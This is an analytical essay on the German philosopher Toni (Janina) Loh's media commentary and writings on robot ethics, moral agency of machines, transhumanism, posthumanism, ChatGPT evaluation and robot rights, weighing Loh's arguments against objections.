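# Toni (Janina) Loh's public commentary on robots and AI in German-language media

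## Toni (Janina) Loh's work and public role

Toni Loh (born in 1984) is a German philosopher of technology who works mainly on responsibility, robot ethics, and trans- and posthumanism. Transhumanism aims to improve humans through technology, up to radical life extension. Loh instead belongs to critical posthumanism, which questions the idea of the human inherited from European humanism. Loh wrote German introductions to trans- and posthumanism (2018) and to robot ethics (2019), and has discussed these subjects for more than a decade in newspapers, on the radio, in schools and in evening courses. Older publications appeared under the name Janina Sombetzki, and those from about 2017 to 2024 mostly under Janina Loh. *About Toni Loh*, a speaker page from the Cologne philosophy festival phil.cologne, uses the present name and lists the pronouns as none, they/them or neopronouns.

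### From responsibility to robots

Loh studied philosophy and German linguistics at the Humboldt University in Berlin and stayed for a doctorate on responsibility under Volker Gerhardt and Rahel Jaeggi. According to a curriculum vitae from December 2017 (Loh 2017, *Lebenslauf*), the doctorate ran from 2009 to 2013 and included six months in New York under the philosopher Nancy Fraser. The thesis came out in 2014 as a book whose title translates as *Responsibility as Concept, Ability, Task*. Loh worked with Ludger Heidbrink at Kiel University from April 2013, then moved to the University of Vienna in April 2016 to work with Mark Coeckelbergh on the philosophy of technology and media.

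Loh's Vienna post ended in 2021, according to *Janina Loh*, a biography from the ZKM Center for Art and Media in Karlsruhe. Loh then left academia for a while and became an in-house ethicist at the Liebenau Foundation, a social-care foundation near Lake Constance. The job included running the foundation's ethics committee, according to Hochschule Bonn-Rhein-Sieg's *Prof. Dr Toni Loh*.

Loh has two professorships at Bonn-Rhein-Sieg, a university of applied sciences outside Bonn, which is why two different titles circulate. The first is an honorary professorship for the ethics of technology and its social contexts, which Loh held alongside the Liebenau job, according to Hochschule Bonn-Rhein-Sieg's *Janina Loh* (2024). The university's *Antrittsvorlesung von Honorarprofessor:in Dr. Janina Loh* (2024) gives 25 April 2024 as the date of the inaugural lecture. The second is a regular professorship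 of applied ethics, "in particular ethics and transformation", which began in October 2024. An author note at AbeBooks lists both, so the later appointment did not replace the earlier one.

Robots came into this career through somebody else's idea. Wendland, Lahn and Vetter (2021), in *Dass Roboter uns Emotionen vorgaukeln, kann sehr wichtig sein*, published the transcript of a podcast of 10 November 2020 in which Loh tells the story to Karsten Wendland, who studies the social effects of technology in Karlsruhe. The Kiel post came with a brief to work on philosophical anthropology, the branch of philosophy that asks what a human being essentially is. Loh had trouble with the classical answers but could not yet say why. At that point Catrin Misselhorn, one of the few philosophers in the German-speaking countries working on robot ethics, invited Loh into a funded project on responsibility between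 humans and machines. Loh knew the theory of responsibility from the thesis, and Misselhorn asked whether they would like to try it out on machines, at least in thought. It must have happened fast. Loh taught a seminar on robot ethics in Kiel in the summer of 2013 and that August sat on a Berlin panel with the title *Do we need robot ethics?*

Loh concedes in the podcast that this answer usually leaves people unsatisfied. The choice of machines over animals or plants was probably a matter of personal preference. Loh found better reasons afterwards: human-like automata already appear in Homer, questions about robots are also questions about what sort of society people want, and a philosophy that starts from them might interest everybody, not only other academics.

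In *Roboterethik*, an introduction published in 2019, Loh considers a self-driving car that causes an accident. The person inside was not steering and so cannot be liable, and the algorithm cannot be guilty. That leaves the manufacturer, but if the car has kept learning while in use, hardly anyone can trace the damage back to the original program or to the later training. Much of the book is about whether the old concept of responsibility can still identify someone to answer for such an accident or whether the concept has to change.

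### The public record

The 2017 CV is the best guide to Loh's early appearances. It lists 3 talks, interviews and events for 2013, 14 for 2015 and 37 for 2017, including academic conferences. The table gives a selection of those for general audiences, along with Loh's own popular articles.

| Type | Outlet or place, and date | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Press interviews | *Auto Bild* (February 2015), *Wired* (May 2015, June 2017), *Spiegel Online* (September 2017) | Self-driving cars |
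| Press interviews | *Die Zeit* (November 2016) | The surgical system DaVinci |
| Radio | WDR5 (October 2014), Deutschlandradio Kultur (May 2015) | Robot ethics |
| Radio | Bayern 2 (November 2017) | Mind uploading and immortality |
| Television | ORF (June 2017) | Robots, morality and responsibility |
| Articles by Loh | *Berliner Gazette* (four by August 2017) | Among others, responsibility and transhumanism |
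| Articles by Loh | Customer magazines of a bakery and a logistics firm (2017) | Automation and work; relationships |
| Adult education | Aalen, Böblingen-Sindelfingen (December 2017) | Responsibility; robots as moral actors |
| Schools | Neustadt am Rübenberge (January 2016), Brunsbüttel (December 2016) | Philosophy as a subject; robot ethics |
| Festivals | phil.cologne, sessions for school classes (2015, 2016, 2017) | Teaching robots morality; cyborgs; responsibility |

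About half of the press interviews in the list concern self-driving cars, which makes sense for a specialist in responsibility in those years. The list gives only titles and topics, so it does not show what Loh said in most of these interviews.

Two conversations from 2020 exist as text, the Karlsruhe podcast and an interview at an internet-industry event in Innsbruck. The Austrian domain registry nic.at published the Innsbruck interview, *Robot ethics* (2020), on 30 March. In it Loh reports receiving over 200 requests a year for panels, interviews and lectures, some from schools. This figure is Loh's own and counts requests, not appearances. The 37 entries for 2017 give some idea of the gap between the two, though demand may well have grown by 2020. Loh took the number as a sign of growing public awareness in the German-speaking countries, but also asked for more, including ethics courses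 for future engineers.

In June 2024, Loh gave a public lecture at Hochschule Bonn-Rhein-Sieg on what ethics and morality have to do with robots. The announcement included questions such as which tasks a robot should be allowed to perform and whether people can trust a medical robot to decide correctly. In May 2026, Loh spoke at the Deutsches Museum Bonn about feminist ethics and the development of AI.

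When Wendland describes the philosopher's role in the podcast as that of a *Wegbegleiter*, a companion on the way, Loh immediately accepts the word. Loh thinks academic philosophy should accompany society through its challenges and take a critical position on them. Critical does not have to mean negative, although Loh knows that philosophers have a reputation as the "grumblers on duty" (Wendland adds "language police"). Philosophers are trained to recognize common patterns of argument, see what trouble an argument will lead to, and use terms carefully. Loh thinks everyone should take this care with terms, because language helps to create and maintain the reality it describes, and people who never think about their words help sustain the norms those words carry.

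Loh is wary of forecasts. When Wendland asks whether machines could come to experience themselves as alive, Loh admits to not knowing, being a philosopher and not a prophet. In the nic.at interview, Loh makes a forecast about driverless cars, then qualifies it with nearly the same line. Loh does take positions, though, and one of them shows how an argument can change between a book and an interview.

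The nic.at interviewer asked what a self-driving car should do when it cannot avoid hitting someone. Loh's answer starts from human dignity in German law. Each person has infinite worth, and infinite quantities do not add up, so two people are worth as much as ten and the car must keep to its programmed path whoever is in the way. Loh grants that many people would find this hard to accept, and therefore doubts that fully driverless cars will arrive at all. Loh makes the same argument in the book, but adds two points missing from the interview. The car first looks for a safe way to swerve, and if it finds none, it brakes as hard as it can in its lane. Loh also admits that the principle strains moral intuition, because as the number of people it would sacrifice goes up, many of us end up conceding that numbers matter somehow. The interview answer was too short to include these points, and Loh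 does not seem to have changed their mind between 2019 and 2020. Loh's other interviews may leave out similar detail.

### The two questions of robot ethics

Most of Loh's public statements presuppose a few concepts, beginning with the robot. The book builds on Misselhorn's definition of a robot as an electromechanical machine with its own body, at least one processor, sensors that collect information about the world, and actuators that turn signals into movement. The machine must also behave autonomously, or at least appear to, and be able to act physically on its surroundings. An ordinary computer does not qualify because it cannot act physically on its surroundings, and DaVinci does not qualify because a surgeon controls it. Chatbots are also excluded, so Loh's remarks about robots do not automatically apply to today's language models, although Loh allows that the conditions are open to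 interpretation and sometimes uses the word more loosely. A social robot is a robot whose job is to interact with people, for example in care, education or sex.

Robot ethicists ask whether such machines can act morally and whether anyone can wrong them. A moral agent is a being that can act morally and be responsible for what it does. A moral patient is a being that others can wrong or have duties towards. Every agent is also a patient, but some patients, such as newborn children, are not agents.

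Asked whether machines can be moral agents, Loh told nic.at "Not at the moment", at least by the usual criteria, because moral action takes judgement, which nobody can yet simulate to the necessary degree. Loh had already discussed the question at greater length in *Roboterethik*, a 2017 article that shares its title with the later book. The article works through the theory of Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, whose *Moral Machines* (2009) treats moral agency as a matter of degree that depends on autonomy and sensitivity to values. Operational morality is the lowest level, where the machine stays entirely under the control of designers and users and merely carries out their values. Their example is a driverless train programmed to stop when there are people on the track. At the level of functional morality, the machine can itself assess a moral problem and respond to it, as the medical advice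 program MedEthEx does in a narrow field. Humans have full moral agency.

The robots Kismet and Cog illustrate the difference. Kismet is a robot head that moves its ears, eyes and lips in response to stimuli such as a human voice, and Wallach and Allen count it as operational. Cog learned by trial and error that a toy car rolls when pushed from the front or back but not from the side. Because nobody had programmed this in, Loh is willing to call Cog a weak functional agent.

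Loh also proposes drawing these lines by type of algorithm. On this scheme, machines with deterministic algorithms, which allow no freedom, are little more than tools. Those with "determined" algorithms, which always reach the same result from the same input but have some freedom in the steps, are operational agents. Those with non-determined algorithms, which also have some freedom in the result, are functional agents, since only they can learn.

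A program that rolls dice has freedom in its results but no sensitivity to values, so the proposal seems able to measure autonomy at best, which is only half of what Wallach and Allen ask for. The classification also dates quickly. In 2017 Loh put self-driving cars among the operational agents because they could not learn, but in the 2019 book their learning is part of the responsibility problem.

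All of this requires only that machines behave *as if* they had certain abilities. The weak AI thesis holds that machines can simulate mental capacities such as intelligence, while the strong thesis holds that they can really have them. (Journalists often use "weak AI" differently, for a system that does only one task.) Wallach and Allen need only the weak thesis. Loh uses the philosopher Stephen Darwall's four kinds of autonomy to mark how far the simulation goes. Loh wrote in 2017 that, for the foreseeable future, machines can at most simulate acting on the weightiest reasons and behaving in ways that outside factors do not fully determine. Setting one's own ends and reflecting on one's own principles remain human. The 2020 answer, "not at the moment", therefore denies machines full, human-style agency but leaves the lower grades open.

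Whether anyone can wrong a robot depends on what kind of value the robot has. Something has instrumental value if it is good for someone else's purposes, and intrinsic value if it counts for its own sake. Anthropocentrism is the view that humans alone, or humans above all, have the highest moral worth. In the strict version that Loh describes in the article, only humans have intrinsic value. In other views, some animals or plants have it too. Loh coins the name "mathenocentrism", from a Greek word for learning, for a possible position in which anything that can learn, or that runs on a certain kind of program, has intrinsic value.

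Some academic colleagues object that robot ethics has no subject matter because ethics is about human action. Loh replies that people already ascribe value to landscapes, ecosystems, houses, cars and smartphones, so even robots incapable of moral action deserve a place in the discussion, and ethics is the obvious field for it. This works as a defence of the discipline, but it does not show that robots are moral patients, since a smartphone also has value for its owner and cannot be wronged. That claim needs a separate argument. Some theorists would rather give up the division into agents and patients altogether, including defenders of the relational approach, who hold that capacities such as responsibility arise only in the interaction between beings.

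## Transhumanism, superintelligence and exaggerated claims about AI

Loh divides what people loosely call transhumanism into three currents with different aims. *Trans- und Posthumanismus* (Loh 2018), a handout for a workshop in Salzburg that April, compares them in a table, translated here. "The posthuman" means whatever each current expects or wants to come after the present human.

| | Transhumanism | Technological posthumanism | Critical posthumanism |
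|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Transform humans by technical improvement | Overcome humans by creating something else | Overcome "the human" by criticism |
| Role of technology | Medium and means | Mainly an end in itself | Core category of the criticism |
| The posthuman | "Human x.0" | Mainly an artificial other | A new understanding of the human |
| Authors (examples) | Nick Bostrom, James Hughes, Max More, Stefan Sorgner, Simon Young | Ray Kurzweil, Marvin Minsky, Hans Moravec, Frank Tipler, Vernor Vinge | Neil Badmington, Karen Barad, Rosi Braidotti, Katherine Hayles, Cary Wolfe |

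Transhumanists regard human evolution as unfinished and want to go through (*trans*) the present human to a better one, which would still be human. Technological posthumanists want to build a machine "superspecies" that will replace us. People would benefit along the way, first by merging with microscopic robots and later by transferring their minds to computers (mind uploading), but Loh calls this a pleasant side effect. Critical posthumanists challenge the pairs of opposites that underlie the humanist picture of the human, such as man/woman and nature/culture, and do not set out to build anything.

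Transhumanism and technological posthumanism are hard to distinguish. The table lists Bostrom as a transhumanist, but he is best known for a book on superintelligence, the technological posthumanists' subject. In *Feministische Ansätze im Trans- und Posthumanismus* (2019), an article for the University of Bern magazine genderstudies, Loh acknowledges that some transhumanists consider technological posthumanism part of transhumanism. Loh separates the two by whether the technology is meant to improve people or produce their successor. One person can want both, so the distinction is better suited to classifying aims than authors.

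### Iron Man, the Hulk and *The Matrix*

In the interview *Iron Man und der Transhumanismus* (Wiener Journal, 25 May 2018), the journalist Monika Jonasch applies the distinctions to film characters and asks whether Iron Man is a transhumanist idea. Loh laughs and more or less agrees, calling him a good example because he is an engineer in a powered suit who stays human inside it. Loh adds, however, that human enhancement is not automatically transhumanism, since cosmetics, sport and prenatal diagnosis also improve people and are now part of everyday life. Transhumanists want to go much further, possibly as far as immortality.

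Jonasch next suggests the Hulk for posthumanism. Loh says no, because we can no more imagine what would come after humans than an ape can imagine a human, a comparison Loh credits to Bostrom. Technological posthumanists, however, are sure that the successor will be a superintelligent computer. Jonasch then suggests *The Matrix*, and Loh agrees with reservations. But the explanation that follows in the printed text is about overcoming the oppositions man/woman and subject/object, which is critical posthumanism and has little to do with machines ruling the world. A reader without the handout could easily confuse the two kinds of posthumanism.

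The organizers' summary of Loh's talk *Trans- und Posthumanismus. Feministischer Blick im Digitalen* (Vienna, 27 June 2019; Loh, 2019) also merges the currents. It describes a single school of thought that considers humans equal to other species and also wants a technically better version of them. Loh attributes these aims to two different groups, a useful distinction that tends to get lost when others summarize it.

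### Loh's criticism of transhumanism

*Die Propheten der Übersteigerung* (Loh, 2018), published in the Austrian weekly *Die Furche* in September 2018, deals only with transhumanism. Loh begins with the biologist Julian Huxley, who took up the word in the 1950s, and then describes transhumanist methods. People who fear they will die before immortality arrives can have their bodies frozen in liquid nitrogen at −196 °C, in the hope of being revived. Loh separates enhancements that already exist, such as implants, drugs for mental performance and embryo testing, from those that transhumanists mostly care about, such as genetic enhancement, mind uploading and drugs that make people morally better. Loh calls most of this second group *Zukunftsmusik*, dreams of the future.

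The article criticizes transhumanists for appealing to reason and rationality as though everybody agreed on what these are, and for treating the natural limits of the body as defects. It also objects that their views are close to utilitarianism, the theory that the right action produces the most happiness overall. Critics of utilitarianism say that it must accept any arrangement that maximizes total happiness, even a racist or sexist one. The article also criticizes most transhumanists for thinking mainly about the individual and showing little interest in the political consequences of their ideas.

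The last two criticisms are hard to reconcile. Someone who thinks only about improving individuals is not adding up everyone's happiness, so the objection to utilitarianism does not apply to the people Loh accuses of political indifference. The charge of indifference is stronger because it concerns who would get the improvements and who would pay for them, but it does not fit every transhumanist. Hughes, whom Loh lists among them, has written at length about how democracies should regulate and share out enhancement.

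Loh's feminist criticism starts from what transhumanism takes from humanism. In genderstudies Loh argues that the humanist picture of the human ranks all other beings below humans and treats the white Western man as the norm among humans. Many transhumanists call their programme a continuation of humanism, and Loh thinks this is one reason so few of them are feminists. Among the technological posthumanists Loh knows of no feminist position worth mentioning. In Loh's account, they have only a superficial interest in humans and value the mind above the body. Loh also finds gender stereotypes in the superintelligences that Kurzweil, Moravec and others imagine, but the article gives no example.

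Martine Rothblatt, a lawyer and futurist, is a partial exception. Rothblatt hopes that virtual worlds will free people from the division into two sexes and let them choose. Loh calls this feminist only "at first glance", because Rothblatt wants a freer and better human but keeps the humanist idea of the human. This is a demanding test, which a good deal of feminism fails along with Rothblatt. Campaigners for women's suffrage also wanted women to have what humanism had promised to humans, and Loh reports in the same article that critical posthumanists fault feminism for failing to break with humanism. Not all other transhumanists ignore the subject, either. Sorgner (2023) traces sexism and the low standing of animals back to the traditional idea of reason, much as a critical posthumanist would.

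The organizers of the Vienna talk announced the more practical question of where patriarchal assumptions and stereotypes are hidden in AI. Loh has stayed with that subject. Rausgegangen's *KI-Perspektiven* lists Loh's lecture at the Bonn event of May 2026 as "What is feminist philosophy of technology and why do we need it?" The organizers' announcement, Center for Science and Thought's *AI Perspectives*, includes power structures, bias in algorithms and data justice among the topics and does not mention superintelligence.

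A reviewer of Loh's 2018 introductory book praised its clear structure and command of the literature, but thought it much easier on critical posthumanism than on transhumanism and technological posthumanism. Loh criticises those two throughout the book and dismisses them at the end as rehashing familiar ideas. The criticism of critical posthumanism takes up barely three pages, and Loh, who does not share it, leaves it without comment. The reviewer pointed out that a sceptic could just as well accuse critical posthumanists of rehashing old postmodern language games. The reviewer was sympathetic to some posthumanist thought, which makes the complaint harder to dismiss.

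Loh's commentary for lay readers has the same imbalance. In the Wiener Journal interview, Loh presents critical posthumanism as mediating between pessimism about technology and boundless faith in it. The genderstudies article lists five complaints that critical posthumanists make about their predecessors and explains how they do better on each, but it includes no objections to critical posthumanism. Loh is open about belonging to this current, so readers know where the judgement comes from, but they have to look elsewhere for the case against it.

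### From one machine to "the machine"

Three of Loh's arguments against exaggerated claims about AI come from an interview with RiskNET, a German portal for risk managers. The interview is undated, but Loh was writing *Roboterethik* at the time, so it took place in 2019 at the latest.

Loh compares chess computers with avalanche dogs to illustrate a mistake in how people talk about machines. When people hear that a chess computer beats humans, they begin to wonder what "the machine" will do next. Avalanche dogs are also better than humans at finding people under snow, yet nobody begins to wonder about "the animals". Each machine, like each trained dog, is good at something in particular, and being better than humans at one thing doesn't imply being better at others. The chess computer is therefore no evidence that a machine with every human ability is on its way.

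Loh says much the same in the Wiener Journal, where Loh is fascinated by how quickly people move from actual lawnmowers and vacuum cleaners to an abstract super-machine with every imaginable function. Loh then ventures that we are still very far from a machine that can be used for any purpose and is therefore comparable to a human. Just before this, Loh had called humanoid learning robots such as iCub "quite close" to the visions of science-fiction films. Loh also applied the rule in a 2020 podcast with Wendland and colleagues, declining to describe a relationship to robots in general because it depended on the robot, but looking forward to meeting a partner's new vacuum cleaner and giving it a name.

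The premise about particular abilities was reasonable in 2018 but is false now. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and Loh discusses it in a chapter of *Künstliche Intelligenz im Healthcare-Sektor*, a January 2024 volume edited by Klein. Loh writes there that this one technology is changing work in services, journalism, education and health care, a far wider range than an avalanche dog has. By 2026 a single general-purpose model can write software, prove new theorems and explain both to a beginner. Loh could still defend the forecast as literally true, since a language model does not mow lawns. But the argument needed machines to be narrow, and these models are not narrow even though they fall short of universal.

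Part of the argument still holds. Skill at one task does not prove skill at another, and anyone who makes a claim about "AI" should say which system they mean. Even if machines have general ability, it remains an open question whether they really have mental capacities or only simulate them. But the argument is no longer reassuring. In an interview by Heil in *Künstliche Intelligenz außer Kontrolle?*, the writer Karl von Wendt points to warnings about uncontrollable AI from the researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. These researchers know very well what a particular system can and cannot do. They may be wrong, but their worry does not come from confusing one machine with all machines.

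### Whether we want it

Loh's complaint about Bostrom is that he asks which values we should give a strong AI and skips the question of whether we want one. Spelled out, the reasoning seems to be this:

1. The values of a strong AI matter only if somebody builds one.
2. Whether somebody builds one is up to people.
3. People should decide by asking whether it is desirable, and showing that it is feasible does not settle that.
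4. So the question of whether we want a strong AI comes before the question of its values.

Loh regularly criticises the neglect of moral questions in technology. In the Wiener Journal, Loh says that technological posthumanists in principle care only about feasibility, and that engineers in particular often lack awareness of the moral side. Large industrial companies have invited Loh to speak to them about this.

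The problem is in the last step, because whether a strong AI is desirable depends heavily on whether anyone could give it decent values. We can hardly answer Loh's question without working on Bostrom's. It also makes sense to prepare for something one would rather avoid, as a town does when it builds a flood wall.

Bostrom would probably object to the description as well. His *Superintelligence* (2014) is largely about how such a machine could end in catastrophe, and it recommends holding back dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones. Effective altruists have taken up many of these ideas. According to heise online's *Missing Link*, they count an out-of-control superintelligence, along with nuclear war and man-made pandemics, among the catastrophes that humanity must avoid at all costs. Loh can reply that people who fear a bad superintelligence may still assume that we want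 a good one. I think that is fair, but it is a narrower criticism than saying that Bostrom skips the question.

This argument does not depend on Loh's forecast that strong AI is not coming any time soon, and the forecast even weakened it. If the forecast is right, asking whether we want strong AI is about as pointless as asking which values it should have. Loh's question becomes more worth asking as such a machine gets closer.

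### Technology as fate

Loh also objects to technological determinism, the view that technology follows its own course and society can only adapt. People who regard a technology as inevitable see no alternatives to choose from, so their belief helps to bring about the outcome they predict.

In an article for *Die Furche*, Loh gives the example of Huxley, who compared humanity to someone suddenly promoted to run the business of evolution and unable to turn the job down. Loh writes that transhumanists consider the urge to surpass oneself part of human nature, and then call on people to take part in their own technological evolution. In the 2018 book, Loh argues that transhumanists cannot adequately explain why so many people refuse if the urge is natural, and end up treating the refusal as a kind of illness.

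A defender of Bostrom can offer a more serious version of determinism. *Superintelligence* discusses the conjecture that, unless research stops altogether, people will eventually develop every important capability that technology makes possible. This requires only that there be many companies and states, any of which can go ahead when the others hold back. Loh's argument shows that believing in fate is harmful, but not that the belief is false, so it does not refute the conjecture. Part of Loh's case still holds, however capable machines become, because the conjecture leaves open when a technology arrives, who controls it and what comes first, and people who have given up on choosing will not choose those things either.

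### ChatGPT and the reduction to figures

In a chapter on ChatGPT in Klein's volume, Loh calls the usual view of generative AI dualistic and therefore one-sided. Loh considers it premature to see ChatGPT either purely as a relief for its users or as a danger to jobs and humanity. Loh instead proposes that evaluators first say as concretely as possible what they are judging (such as a particular language model, an app or a robot), where people will use it and what they need to decide.

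They then work through four groups of questions:

- **Production and design:** Did the makers exploit click workers, and how much energy does a query take?
- **Autonomy and tasks:** Can anyone stop the system from making things up, and should it refuse some requests?
- **Data and safety:** Who can see what users type, and whose data went into the training?
- **Context of use:** What happens to the people who work where the system arrives?

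The chapter mostly asks these questions and leaves the answers to the evaluators. It does not revisit the forecast about all-purpose machines.

Loh told RiskNET that the biggest risk is the reduction of people to figures. This risk does not depend on strong AI, since a bank can reduce an applicant to a credit score with conventional software. Of everything Loh told RiskNET, this warning has aged best, because more capable systems can score more people on more things. It also connects with Loh's criticism of technological posthumanism, which, as genderstudies explains, treats the human mind as fully reducible to information and data. The philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff has a related concern. In *Bei SRF Sternstunde Philosophie*, Mühlhoff (2026) announced a Swiss television conversation about the real dangers of AI, focusing on AI as a "technology for sorting people" and on the growing ties between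 technology companies and the state.

Loh's own method does use some numbers, however. Evaluators may score each answer from 2 for morally very good down to −2 for unacceptable, and the final result may also be a number. They score technologies, not people, so the method does not do what Loh warns against in the RiskNET interview. But if evaluators add up the scores, two merely good answers cancel out an unacceptable one. Loh lets evaluators decide how to turn a result into a decision, and someone who believes that human dignity cannot be added up has reason to tell them not to use a sum.

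## Robot rights and the relational approach

When nic.at asked in March 2020 whether people should treat robots well, Loh cited an argument by Kate Darling, who studies robots at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Darling proposes rights for social robots, even though these machines feel no pain and do not notice when someone wrongs them. She draws on Immanuel Kant, who opposed cruelty to animals because he believed that people who practise it degenerate morally. In a footnote to a 2016 chapter on robot ethics, Loh had already traced the argument to section 17 of the second part of Kant's *Metaphysics of Morals* and added Darling's conclusion that people would find it easier to stay "human" if robots had rights.

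### What Darling's argument protects

Spelled out, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Some robots look or behave so much like living things that people react to them as if they were alive.
2. People who get used to treating such robots cruelly become more likely to treat other people cruelly.
3. Society has good reason to prevent that.
4. Legal protection for these robots would help to prevent it.
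5. So the law should protect them, whether or not they can feel anything.

Flattery (2023), in *The Kant-inspired indirect argument for non-sentient robot rights*, calls the argument indirect because it works even if robots can never have moral status. Darling (2015), in *Extending Legal Protection to Social Robots*, notes that advocates of robot rights often wait for machines that are "just like us", as in the film *Blade Runner*. In the novel the film is based on, the main character falls in love with an android that only pretends to love him back. Darling's proposal is for machines like that android.

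The second premise is an empirical claim, and Loh gave nic.at no evidence for it. Loh also moved between saying that mistreating robots makes people worse and saying that it "reveals our bad character". Only the first claim supports a law, because if kicking a robot dog merely shows what someone is already like, a ban hides the behaviour without changing their character.

The fourth premise supports a prohibition, which is less than a right. A town can forbid people to smash its war memorial without giving the memorial any rights. Under this argument, the law protects the people whom someone who kicks a robot might hurt next. Kicking the robot does not wrong it, so the robot does not become a moral patient.

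For this reason Loh counts Darling's position among the "exclusive approaches", Loh's name for theories that base moral standing on a property that some beings have and others, usually including machines, lack. Lenhart (2020) explains in *Rezension*, a review of Loh's *Roboterethik*, that most of these theories treat robots as tools and grant them rights only in a very restricted sense. Humans remain the standard for moral standing. Darling's argument would not protect a faceless industrial arm, even if it could suffer, because nobody feels for it.

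Kant's argument against cruelty to animals leaves out the obvious reason, that cruelty hurts the animal. That omission doesn't matter for a robot that feels nothing, so the argument suits robots better than animals.

### What Loh says about legal rights

Loh did not call for legal rights for robots in either of the 2020 conversations. In the nic.at answer, Loh attributed the argument to Darling and Kant without agreeing or disagreeing. In *Roboterethik*, Loh mentions that people grant rights to some non-human things, but leaves open what kind of value robots have.

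The book also reports on a plan in the European Parliament to make some robots "electronic persons". Self-learning machines would go on a public register, own assets and carry compulsory liability insurance. The model is the public limited company, which is not human but can act and be liable. Loh expected people to discuss such ideas more often as existing law ran out of answers, but did not recommend them. (The Parliament itself moved away from the plan in October 2020, when a resolution on liability called legal personality for AI systems unnecessary.)

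An electronic person has little in common with Darling's protected robot. This legal status exists so that accident victims can be compensated, and it need not make kicking the robot an offence. Loh's 2017 academic article uses "rights" in another sense, describing moral patients as bearers of *moral* rights. Someone can believe that a being has moral rights without wanting any new law.

### Capacities that nobody has alone

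Loh's own sympathies were apparent in the podcast of November 2020. In the transcript by Wendland and colleagues, Loh explains that exclusive approaches start from the question of what distinguishes humans from robots, in order to secure the special position of humans. Loh says that even approaches that go beyond anthropocentrism and include some animals or plants always exclude someone, and that machines are always among the excluded.

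Loh calls theories "inclusive approaches" if they open the moral community to non-human beings, including machines, without measuring them against humans. Loh described the relational approach as the way they do this. On this view, free will, consciousness, intelligence, responsibility and autonomy develop only when human and non-human beings do something together, and no single being has them as attributes. We could then ascribe consciousness only to the arrangement (*Gefüge*) as a whole, not to the human or the robot in it.

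Loh takes this step because anyone who can ascribe a capacity to a being can also deny it, and people have often used such denials against other people.

Wendland then asked whether robots can act morally. Loh replied "jein", a German blend of *ja* and *nein*. Saying yes would have made Loh an exclusive thinker, because the question uses human morality as the standard, and a plain no would presumably have done the same.

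Eight months earlier, Loh had answered nic.at with "Not at the moment". Earlier still, in Stanzl's (2018) newspaper article *Roboter wie halbwüchsige Kinder*, Loh had reported that most experts think robots can act ethically only in a weak sense, since they have only certain cognitive abilities and simulate emotional behaviour. Loh compared medical advice programs with adolescents, arguing that the programs do not decide on their own but matter so much to the people around them that we can call them functionally moral.

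These answers are compatible, because the two earlier ones use the usual criteria, as Loh expressly told nic.at, while "jein" rejects those criteria. But they commit Loh to different things. A machine with good judgement would make "not at the moment" out of date, whereas no machine could turn "jein" into a yes. Wendland doubted that anyone can avoid measuring robots against humans. He said that even if a robot told us it could act morally, we could not check whether this was true or just a good imitation. He asked Loh for a way out, but moved on to questions from a colleague before Loh could reply.

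### A patient refuses her medicine

An example in *Roboterethik* shows what difference the choice of approach makes. A care robot in a patient's home monitors whether she takes her medicine, and one day she refuses. Loh asks whether the robot should force her, or tell her relatives or her doctor, but does not give an answer.

Someone who takes an exclusive approach first decides the moral status of each party. The patient is a moral agent with intrinsic value and may refuse treatment. The robot lacks judgement, so it is a tool and nobody can blame it. Its manufacturer and the care service must decide in advance what it will do and are responsible for the result. If the patient throws a cup at the robot, she damages property, and Darling might worry that doing so encourages bad habits in the patient.

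Someone who takes an inclusive approach looks first at what happens between the patient and the robot. The robot makes it harder for her to skip a tablet, but without it she might have to move into a home where staff watch her around the clock, so it also preserves some of her autonomy. The call to the doctor results from her refusal, the robot's program and the contact list her daughter typed in. This is the better description of the household, and a designer could learn more from it than from a list of the robot's abilities.

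In a paper on robotic caregivers, the philosopher David Gunkel contrasts using the robots as tools with accepting them as companions that take another person's place and that we increasingly need to care about. He finds neither option entirely satisfactory.

The relational description has trouble with pain. Suppose the tablet was a painkiller and the patient's hip now hurts. If consciousness belongs only to the whole arrangement, then neither she nor the robot alone has the awareness of her pain. But a nurse needs to know whom to give the tablet to, and the hip that hurts is the patient's.

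### Two relational ideas

Loh's version combines two ideas that can be held separately. One comes from Gunkel and from Mark Coeckelbergh, with whom Loh worked in Vienna. They argue that how we should treat a robot depends on our relations with it, so we don't need to agree on its properties first. Gunkel also calls the question of the machine the other side of the question of the animal. Loh recounts that Descartes put animals and machines in the same class, and that animals left it only in the twentieth century.

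The other idea comes from Karen Barad, a physicist and feminist theorist, who holds that separate things with fixed properties do not exist before they interact. At the end of the podcast, Wendland called Loh an expert in new materialism, Barad's school of thought. In a 2020 review of *Roboterethik*, Jascha Bareis, a researcher at Wendland's institute, names Barad, Donna Haraway and Loh as examples of the inclusive thinkers in the book. Lenhart mentions Haraway's ethics of kinship, which can include robots, and Lucy Suchman's view that humans and machines continually shape each other. Lenhart also notes that Loh does not openly evaluate these approaches but seems to like them a good deal.

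Someone can accept that duties depend on relations without accepting that experiences such as pain do too. Parents owe their own child things that they do not owe the child next door, but whether the child has a toothache does not depend on that relation.

### Does past misuse justify giving up on capacities?

When Bareis interviewed Loh on the podcast, Loh expanded on the historical argument. People have denied abilities to those with a different skin colour, a disability or a supposed ethnicity, and thereby denied that they were fully human. Claims about what a being essentially is have also started wars. Loh gives a gentler version of the argument in *Ich und es*, a magazine article on relationships with objects, writing that people disagree about which things have a soul and that the answer depends partly on culture. Aristotle represents the classical Western view, but in Shinto and Germanic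 mythology objects can have souls.

People can disagree about a question that has a right answer, though, and the history is at least as good evidence that this question has one. Slave owners who denied that enslaved people could reason or feel as their owners did were wrong about the facts, and their opponents told them so. If no being has such capacities of its own, we can no longer say that the slave owners were wrong about the facts.

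Arguments based on a being's capacities have also widened moral concern. Jeremy Bentham wrote in 1789 that the question about animals was whether they could suffer, not whether they could reason or talk. Peter Singer, whom Loh's book cites on animal ethics, based much of the modern case for animals on their capacity to suffer.

The relational approach can also exclude beings that people feel no attachment to. Many people are devoted to their dog but eat pork without thinking about the pig, although the two animals can probably suffer about equally. With robots, a relational test would favour Paro, the furry robot seal used with dementia patients, over a machine that nobody finds cute. Henrik Skaug Sætra makes a related objection in *Should Robots Have Standing?*, a collection edited by Gerdes, Coeckelbergh and Gunkel (2022). He calls the relational approach "neo-anthropocentric" because it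 puts humans back at the centre by making a robot's standing depend on how they relate to it.

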